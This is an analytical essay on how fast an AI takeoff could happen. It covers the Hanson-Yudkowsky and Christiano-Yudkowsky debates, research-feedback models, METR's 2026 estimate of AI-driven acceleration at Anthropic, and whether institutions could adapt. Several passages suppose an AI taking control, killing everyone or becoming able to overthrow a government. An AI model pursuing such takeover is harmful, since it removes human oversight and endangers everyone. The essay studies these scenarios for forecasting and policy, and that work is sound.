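By 2011, when he debated Yudkowsky in person, Hanson had reduced their dispute mainly to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are (*Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson, 2011). He accepts that if they are chunky enough, one team's AI could find further insights faster than all the other teams combined, and could within weeks know more than the rest of the world.

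Hanson does not count the ordinary advantages of software as insights of this kind. A program can run faster than a brain, and its developers can edit its code. Because every competing AI team has these advantages, they would explain why AI overtakes people but not why one AI overtakes all the others.

Robin Hanson gives several reasons for thinking that big insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees the same pattern in academic work, where progress doesn't come in big jumps in any field if you measure it by how often people cite each paper. He credits the human lead over chimpanzees to culture, which language made much easier to pass on, and doesn't think a big change in brain design is needed to explain it. Older AI researchers had told him that new designs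 were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He thought AI's recent successes came mostly from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

These are reasonable grounds for doubting any particular claim of a breakthrough. But they describe typical ideas, and Yudkowsky's scenario needs only one very unusual idea. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that if the first AI to beat the best human researchers produces 10 or 100 times as many insights per week as they do, its owner could pull far ahead even if every insight is small. Hanson's argument relies on the rest of the world having more researchers than any single team, and AI researchers could change that.

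The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson explained the shift by saying that contrarians usually win such debates.

### What makes a lead larger or smaller

If AI researchers do most of the work, a lot depends on whether rival teams have similar ones. Hanson drew up his 2008 list of what widens or narrows a lead by imagining several firms competing to make the next lawn mower or cell phone. Of its fifteen factors, these matter most for AI:

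| The leader gets further ahead when | The leader stays closer to the rest when |
|---|---|
| quality depends on a few crucial choices (lumpy design) | information about each firm's work leaks out |
| earlier wins help to produce later ones | firms share standards, so they can use what leaks |
| firms start with very unequal resources | firms need each other's products |
| seizing a resource costs much less than it is worth | there are many competitors |
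| laws stop firms from sharing information | antitrust rules limit how much anyone can win |

Some of these factors affect one another. A leaked trick is of little use to a rival whose system works completely differently, so leaks matter much more when firms share standards. Lumpy design helps the leader, but if the crucial choice is a simple idea, one departing employee can take it to a competitor.

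Hanson thinks history supports his view. The form of life that won on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors, but the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much smaller leads over theirs. He attributes the difference mainly to information, which leaks much more easily between people than it did between early forms of life.

Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but thought it left out what mattered most. He added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more, and used it to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also thought competitors share less when they have different values and each wants to be first. Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but rival AI projects might keep their secrets. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why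 earlier wins should help AIs more than they help human teams with good tools.

### A slightly worse AI

Christiano's 2018 essay rests on the claim that before an incredibly capable AI arrives, a slightly worse one will have transformed the world. His argument doesn't depend on leaks or on thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate the essay passage by passage.

Investors have a strong reason to fund less powerful AI first. If a company can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker one that would still transform the world. The investor would have earned enormous profits for those six months, so someone would probably have done it. Christiano makes a similar argument about self-improvement. If a system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an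 earlier system, perhaps years earlier, could have done it in a month, and that system would have taken off first.

Christiano says that a slow takeoff means faster progress. In a slow takeoff, weak AI has a large effect before superintelligence exists, so the world changes sooner than it would if little happened until superintelligence arrived.

He doesn't expect the last stage to be slow either. He told Yudkowsky that AI might take about a year to double the speed of AI research, then six months to double it again, then three. If the intervals keep halving, the last stage can take only weeks, even if the takeoff starts gradually.

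### Four years, then one

Christiano turned his view into a test. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. Doubling over four years takes about 19% a year, because

$$2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$$

Uneven growth, such as four years at 10%, 15%, 22% and 30%, would also double output. World output was growing at 3 or 4% a year when Christiano and Yudkowsky talked, and at that rate it takes about twenty years to double. In Christiano's picture, growth rises to around 19% and stays high for several years before it reaches 100%. He contrasts this with a fast takeoff, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

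A takeoff can pass this test and still feel sudden, as *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with an example. Suppose AI can do any work people can, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table sets human output at 100 and leaves out its normal growth.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
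| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and normal growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in year 5 alone. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but in year 2, just three years earlier, an economist would have seen 7% growth, which some countries manage without AI.

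AI output tripling each year is roughly the borderline for passing the test. If it grew tenfold each year, the takeoff would fail, because the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. In the four years before that, AI would have raised output by about 12% on top of normal growth.

The real figure might be close to the borderline. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a finding from the research organization Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of about 3.3 per year. If economic output from AI rose in proportion, it would grow slightly faster than the borderline rate, even before counting better software. But output won't necessarily rise in proportion, because a firm that doubles its computing power seldom gets twice as much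 useful work done.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. One case that nearly qualifies began around 1300. World output doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. Kokotajlo doesn't count it, partly because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, which makes this case different from a sudden takeoff.

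### Why investment should use up the easy gains

Christiano's case for gradual progress depends on many people looking for improvements in the right places. In 2021 he estimated that AI research spending was around $10 billion a year, and he expected it to reach trillions later. He thought AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory had taken on a problem where the best earlier programs came from individual programmers, and that even this jump equaled only a few years of normal progress. Once many well-funded teams have tried everything that looks profitable, one team may still improve suddenly by learning a trick the others already know, but the best system in the world should improve steadily.

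Christiano named two things that would change his mind. If total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year, he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. A cautious developer might have good safety reasons to keep AI out of research, but if the AI's capabilities kept growing in the meantime, lifting the restriction could set off the kind of jump that Christiano otherwise doubts.

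Yudkowsky replied that companies can spend heavily on related work without spending anything on the right idea. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with that kind of hardware was trying to build a similar system. He understood Christiano to be claiming that nobody could be in a position to spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to superintelligence before someone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this might be true but saw no reason to assume it.

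It's hard to settle this by looking at history, because whether a field counts as crowded depends on where you draw its boundaries. Few people were building powered airplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight if you include balloons and airships. Christiano also expected Nvidia, which by his estimate sold its chips at about ten times cost, to lose its lead as Google and others caught up, but in 2024 it became the most valuable company in the world. Investment in a field doesn't always close a gap quickly, even when the profits are obvious.

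### An economy that stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky mainly objects to using world output as the measure at all. In the scenario he considers most likely, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Growth never reaches 19% in a year, because regulators and people's habits mostly block weaker AI.

His examples are deliberately ordinary. Flawless machine translation wouldn't make it legal for people to work in another country. AI that builds houses would run into the laws that already stop people from building them. He imagines that the company behind the world-ending AI could also have used it to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators wouldn't have approved the car until a few years after the world ended. An AI powerful enough to get around governments wouldn't need to sell products to customers.

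Christiano answered that much of the economy isn't so tightly restricted. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and he thought it unlikely that every country would prevent this. He also didn't think growth required everyone to change their habits. Google already made up about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20%.

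Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano thought the world would very likely see a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late for the warning to be useful. But if Yudkowsky was right, he could win the bet only after the world had ended.

If AI raises growth in world output to 10% and then 20% a year, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, and governments would have at least a little time to react. Ordinary growth is not reassuring, because Yudkowsky expects it right up to a fast takeoff and Christiano expects it until AI becomes a large part of the economy. Rules that slow the spread of AI also make growth a weaker warning sign, because they hold back the useful systems that would raise it but don't necessarily limit what a laboratory can build in private.

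Even without regulation, output can be a misleading measure of what AI can do. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same shopping basket now costs 55% as much as before. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs about 50% as much, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the cost of the basket.

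### Who was right in 2008?

Hanson and Yudkowsky made predictions that people can now check. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he himself had expected. That is true for some of the predictions, but Hanson did better on several that matter a lot for the basement scenario.

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts about the world by hand. Hanson admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Today's leading models don't use it. Hanson also thought human brain emulations were slightly more likely than not to arrive before other human-level AI, and they are still a distant prospect. His timing looks even worse. He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a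 century away, perhaps several, a forecast that would be very hard to defend now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Hanson was right about hardware. He wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". A year later AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, did this by running a large neural network on graphics chips. Developers have been adding computing power ever since. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. He could still say that developers need so much computing power only because they haven't found the right algorithm. Byrnes thinks so too, but neither of them has produced such an algorithm.

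Hanson was also closer to right about whether AI projects would be able to use each other's work. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI designs varied so much that one system's improvements would be very hard to transfer to another, which would keep any gains local. Hanson replied that new technologies often start out in many different styles and then settle on one. Most leading models now use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Yudkowsky was partly right, though. Developers still train most large models from scratch, and two separately trained language models can't easily merge what they know, so ideas spread mostly through people.

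It's harder to say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about generality. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's belief that AI would need separate work for each kind of task. One fairly simple design can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. But in the original debate Yudkowsky had mainly predicted that human-level AI would work across many fields, which isn't quite the same as predicting that its design would be simple. They also disagreed about whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones. The transformer was a big insight, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of many small improvements on GPT-3.

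The evidence from 2026 matters most for Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about human knowledge. Hanson thought a powerful AI would need the vast knowledge people had accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as a win. Language models then supported Hanson's view, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But this autumn one of these models refuted an assumption that human experts had relied on for 27 years. Models seem to have needed human knowledge to get started, as Hanson expected, but learning from it hasn't limited them to the human level.

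Hanson's correct predictions make the basement scenario less likely, because a small team would struggle to pay for the computing power and its rivals could copy a good idea. But they don't show that a takeoff would be slow. He forecast a transition lasting about a decade by extending past trends. He used the same method to forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, which appears to have been badly wrong.

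## The case for a fast takeoff inside the largest AI companies

Many people who expect a fast takeoff now expect it to start in a company with enormous computing resources, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They think today's methods will keep improving until AI can do most AI research, and that each generation of AI will then help build the next one faster. Byrnes's argument relies instead on an undiscovered algorithm that runs on a gaming card.

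*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, is a month-by-month story of how this could happen. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because programming is only one part of research. By September OpenBrain has a model that is better at AI research than any person, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence. The takeoff lasts about nine months, which is fast on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scale.

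### Chips that turn into researchers

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply these trends and round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A small team benefits from cheaper chips and can copy published algorithms, but it can't match the largest companies' spending.

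If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would be ten billion times larger after a decade. Genewein and colleagues don't know how much more capable that would make AI. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, ability would rise by only one step a year. Self-improvement could make it rise much faster, though they treat this as one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger systems, new kinds of AI, and huge numbers of AIs working together.

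Large companies would also have the most AIs doing research. Training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies afterwards. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the number is probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the computing capacity coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

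### When the loop speeds up

Better AI can do more research, but researchers use up the easy improvements first. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Economists often model research with an equation like this one:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, measured so that doubling it doubles the research a fixed set of chips can do. $R$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 1$, a research team of fixed size adds the same amount to $A$ every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

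As long as people do the research, $R$ grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling now takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and an assumed 12 months for the first doubling.

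| $\lambda$ (equal to $r$ here) | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |

A $\lambda$ above 1 would mean two researchers get more than twice as much done as one, which is unlikely. The table varies only $\lambda$ to keep the arithmetic simple, but lowering $\beta$ shortens the doublings in the same way as raising $\lambda$.

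With $\lambda = 2$, growth would become infinite after two years. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before then, but nobody knows at what point. With $\lambda = 1.2$, growth wouldn't become infinite for more than seven and a half years, and progress would still accelerate but look slow for years.

The length of the first doubling therefore matters as much as $r$. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months when people did nearly all the research. They guessed that millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two, and used one month in their examples. With $r = 3$, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, which they call a "fizzle", but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That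 is roughly how fast the best AI systems were improving when Eth and Davidson wrote, including gains from new hardware, but the systems would already be able to do AI research.

Their examples hold $\lambda$ at 1 and vary only $\beta$. If $\lambda$ were 3 and $\beta$ were 1, each doubling would take 25% as long as the last, compared with 63% in their version. So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

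### Forethought's estimate of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI automates anything. In this model, if human research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows $r$ times as fast, so $r$ is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson's most relevant data were on image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published in the field, and estimated a median $r$ of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much game-playing AI learns from its data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

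Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double $r$. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. These adjustments gave a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers had made all this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed.

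They hesitated to give a probability, but put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion" at 30 to 60%. They meant that progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips once AI had fully automated AI research, if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

This is an attempt to measure the strength of the loop, which Bostrom's equation left open. But the adjustments are educated guesses, and each could be large enough to change the result from an explosion to a fizzle. Counting authors is also a crude way to measure effort, since a few people at a leading company may matter more than thousands of others. And Epoch measured how efficiently developers could train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently a company can run one. Eth and Davidson think the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. Companies would also keep buying chips, which makes an explosion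 more likely than if hardware were fixed.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers can propose ideas very quickly, but testing those ideas uses the same scarce chips. *AI 2027* accounts for this limit in its scenario for September 2027, where 300,000 AI researchers each think fifty times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for experiments.

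Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as much labor with the same chips then brings about 3.5 times as much progress. The formula also shows why a fixed supply of chips could turn an explosion into a fizzle. Suppose that labor and experiments grew in step while Epoch's image-recognition researchers were at work. If experiments stop growing, only the labor part of the formula rises, and an $r$ of 1.4 falls to about 0.77. Acceleration would need an original $r$ above 1.8.

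Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also reveal a lot about large systems. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as designing better tools for existing models.

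These are plausible ways to reduce the problem, but Eth and Davidson concede that they may not be enough. As the best systems grow, experiments that need little compute today may stop being informative. Some algorithms work only at a large scale, so researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of hardware let them test algorithms they couldn't test before.

Training takes time as well as chips, and a large run can last for months. If every new generation of AI researchers needs a run that long, progress can't speed up much. But companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months no matter how many runs there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total stays under eight months. Davidson separately estimated that retraining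 would multiply the time from automated research to superhuman AI by between one and three. That delay could turn a takeoff of several months into one of more than a year.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Research also has parts that AI may not speed up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers a team that spends half its time on coding and half on work that can't be sped up. Even instant coding would at most double the team's output, and coding ten times faster would multiply it by about 1.8.

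Eth and Davidson answer that people would move to whatever work remained. If AI could do 95% of the tasks, human researchers could spend all their time on the other 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before. That would help with reviewing results or choosing what to study next, but extra people can't make an experiment finish sooner. Full automation removes the human bottleneck but leaves the limits on computing and time.

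Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. An agent tests ideas one at a time and keeps those that improve its results. The ordinary agent picks the best available idea 10% of the time and a random one otherwise, while the superintelligent agent picks the best one 90% of the time. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time.

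In the easiest scenario, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast, because even random picks often worked. In the hardest scenarios, where useless ideas heavily outnumbered good ones, it finished 8.6 times as fast on a digital problem and 8.9 times as fast on a physical one. It could never be more than nine times as fast, because it picks deliberately nine times as often. For example, if half of all random picks succeed, the two agents succeed 95% and 55% of the time, a ratio of 1.7. If one random pick in a hundred succeeds, they succeed about 90% and 11% of the time, a ratio of about 8.

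A large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean rapid progress. In the physical scenario, where each test took a hundred times as long as in the digital one, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could invent new materials or medicines within days.

This objection is weaker against a takeoff inside an AI company. The ceiling of nine comes from the abilities Luuk gave the agents, and when the weaker agent was a hundred times worse at choosing, the advantage rose to as much as 55 times. The agents also test ideas one after another, while a company with many chips can run thousands of tests at once. Luuk accepts that digital work allows much faster trial and error, and most AI research is digital. But that research still needs chips, and making them is physical work.

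### How much AI already speeds up AI research

This argument was mostly theoretical until this year. The most detailed evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on its models, computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

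The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than the rest of research. Outsiders can't check much of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

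*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects figures the companies have published about their own use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show that researchers rapidly handed work to AI, but they don't measure how much more the researchers discovered as a result.

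Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling research labor. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up, so software has to advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If labor and experiments matter equally and the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase needed today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold, though people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

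Tadepalli doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Researchers who get more done can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that doesn't cover the computing power used for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if experiments don't increase, but only twice as much if the computing power for experiments doubles too. Counting the extra experiments, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

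The dispute affects what we can infer about a full takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson argues that if more labor alone has already doubled the pace, a shortage of chips can't be as restrictive as some economists think, though it could still become a problem later. This argument assumes that only labor has grown faster than before. If Anthropic also sharply increased its experiments, as Tadepalli supposes, we know less about what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

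### Forecasts after the METR report

The strongest reaction came from a group that includes some of the people behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than have the world's best human team working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

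Some of these dates don't depend on a stronger feedback loop. If the current pace continues, AI's judgment about which research to pursue would reach the superhuman level by late 2027, according to a straight-line projection by Lifland and colleagues. An extrapolation from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The projections assume that the recent pace isn't a temporary burst, and there is only about a year of data on it.

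The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan) said on November 13 that he had changed his mind. Earlier this year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel thinks AI research is well suited to what AI does best in mathematics, which is trying things with great persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. Critics say that AI hasn't shown it can ask deep new questions, but Patel replies that AI companies mostly want methods that work, with or without a new theory. One example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier than they did. The comparison with mathematics is weakest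 when it comes to testing, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, but a company may need a large share of its chips to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast two weeks later, expects AI to advance more slowly than Kokotajlo does. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough for governments to need a plan.

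Christiano's latest forecast is more surprising, given his long defense of a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano always said the last stage could be very quick. But he also expected weaker AI to transform the economy first, and world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If his one-in-three scenario came true and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition.

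Several of these forecasters changed their minds at about the same time, partly because of the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues and thinks it "could go either way". But even without further acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

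## Why a fast takeoff might leave society no time to adapt

Davidson's doubt that society could handle AI progress at two or three times its normal speed is a mild form of a common worry. Spelled out as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. People and institutions need years to absorb a major advance in AI.
2. A fast takeoff lasts only days, weeks or months.
3. People can't do most of the adapting before the takeoff begins.
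4. So when the takeoff ends, most of the adapting hasn't happened.

A fast enough takeoff would leave society no time to adapt while it was happening, but people could go on adapting afterwards, as they did for decades after the first factories bought electric motors. Society would never catch up only if something irreversible happened first, such as an AI taking control or a small group using AI to seize a government.

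### How long institutions take

GPT-4 appeared in early 2023, about three months after ChatGPT. One advocate of slowing AI argued that society needs five to ten years to adjust to a change as big as ChatGPT. This estimate was a rough intuition based on guesses about how long people study (three to six years), how long large government projects take (two to ten), and how long workers keep a job, politicians stay in office and badly adapted companies survive (five to ten years each). If it is right, the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* would give society 8 to 15% of the time it needs for such an adjustment.

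The guess about jobs is reasonable for a typical worker. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), the median American employee had been with the same employer for 4.1 years in January 2026, and most of those jobs will last a good while longer. But a fifth of employees had been with their employer for a year or less, so many people can move into new work long before the typical worker changes jobs. Moving is harder for people who lose a job they have held for years. The Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) found that 17% of the men and 14% of the women who lost such jobs between 2023 and 2025 had left the labor force by January 2026.

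Elections would take place within five to ten years, since Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. Many companies would probably need longer to adapt, since American factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

The time it takes to make a government rule varies widely. A 2009 review of 16 federal rules by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that they took about four years on average, with a range of about one year to nearly fourteen. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 401 days for a larger set of rules, but it leaves out any work the agency did before the first public notice. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules took 4.4 years when the agency gave advance notice that it was considering a rule, and about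 half as long when it didn't. Two years is therefore a fair round figure for a major American rule without special complications. An agency also needs a law that gives it the authority to act, and passing one can take years more.

How much of this time a government could save depends on what causes the delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) says the causes are unclear, but distinguishes procedural delays from the technical difficulty of collecting data and making hard judgments. Legislators can shorten a procedure, but they can't make evidence arrive sooner. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key meeting about authorizing the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this may have been partly because American regulators have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The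 government could have dropped that requirement, but it would still have had to wait for the trial.

### A speed limit of 58% a year

The 2023 advocate also argued that releasing models faster than society can absorb them brings almost no extra benefit. Workers first have to learn which parts of their jobs a chatbot can do. Companies then produce more or cut prices, wages adjust, and new industries become profitable. If this takes five to ten years, OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until sometime between 2028 and 2033 and left the public just as well off, because the benefits depended on how quickly companies reorganized rather than on how good the chatbot was.

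The proposed remedy was to let the computing power used in the largest training runs grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each year's limit would be higher than the last by a factor of

$$10^{0.2} \approx 1.58$$

A cap of 100-fold growth per decade in the computing power used to train AI models would allow growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Under that cap, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release a model trained with as much computing power as GPT-4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the actual growth since 2010 at about 4.5-fold a year, which multiplies computing power by more than three million over a decade, compared with 100 under the cap.

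The claim about benefits is hard to accept because it assumes that every new model needs its own five to ten years. Companies don't have to adapt to models in the order they come out. A company that adopts AI late can go straight to the best system, just as some countries built mobile networks without running telephone lines to every house first. Slower releases could even waste money, because companies would reorganize around a weak tool and then again around a better one. Some people also adapt to new models very quickly, as OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents did this summer.

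The cap is easier to defend as a way to reduce harm. Its advocate guessed that the model behind the first ChatGPT would eventually move about 10% of labor to different work, and GPT-4 another 4%. Workers and governments would cope with these shifts much more easily over several years than over three months.

Even so, the cap would miss much of what could drive a takeoff. It limits only raw computing power, so effective compute could still grow almost fivefold a year if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. It also wouldn't apply to the basement scenario, because the training run Byrnes imagines would be far below the limit.

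### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, gives a reason to worry about adaptation even if takeoff takes longer than days or weeks. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

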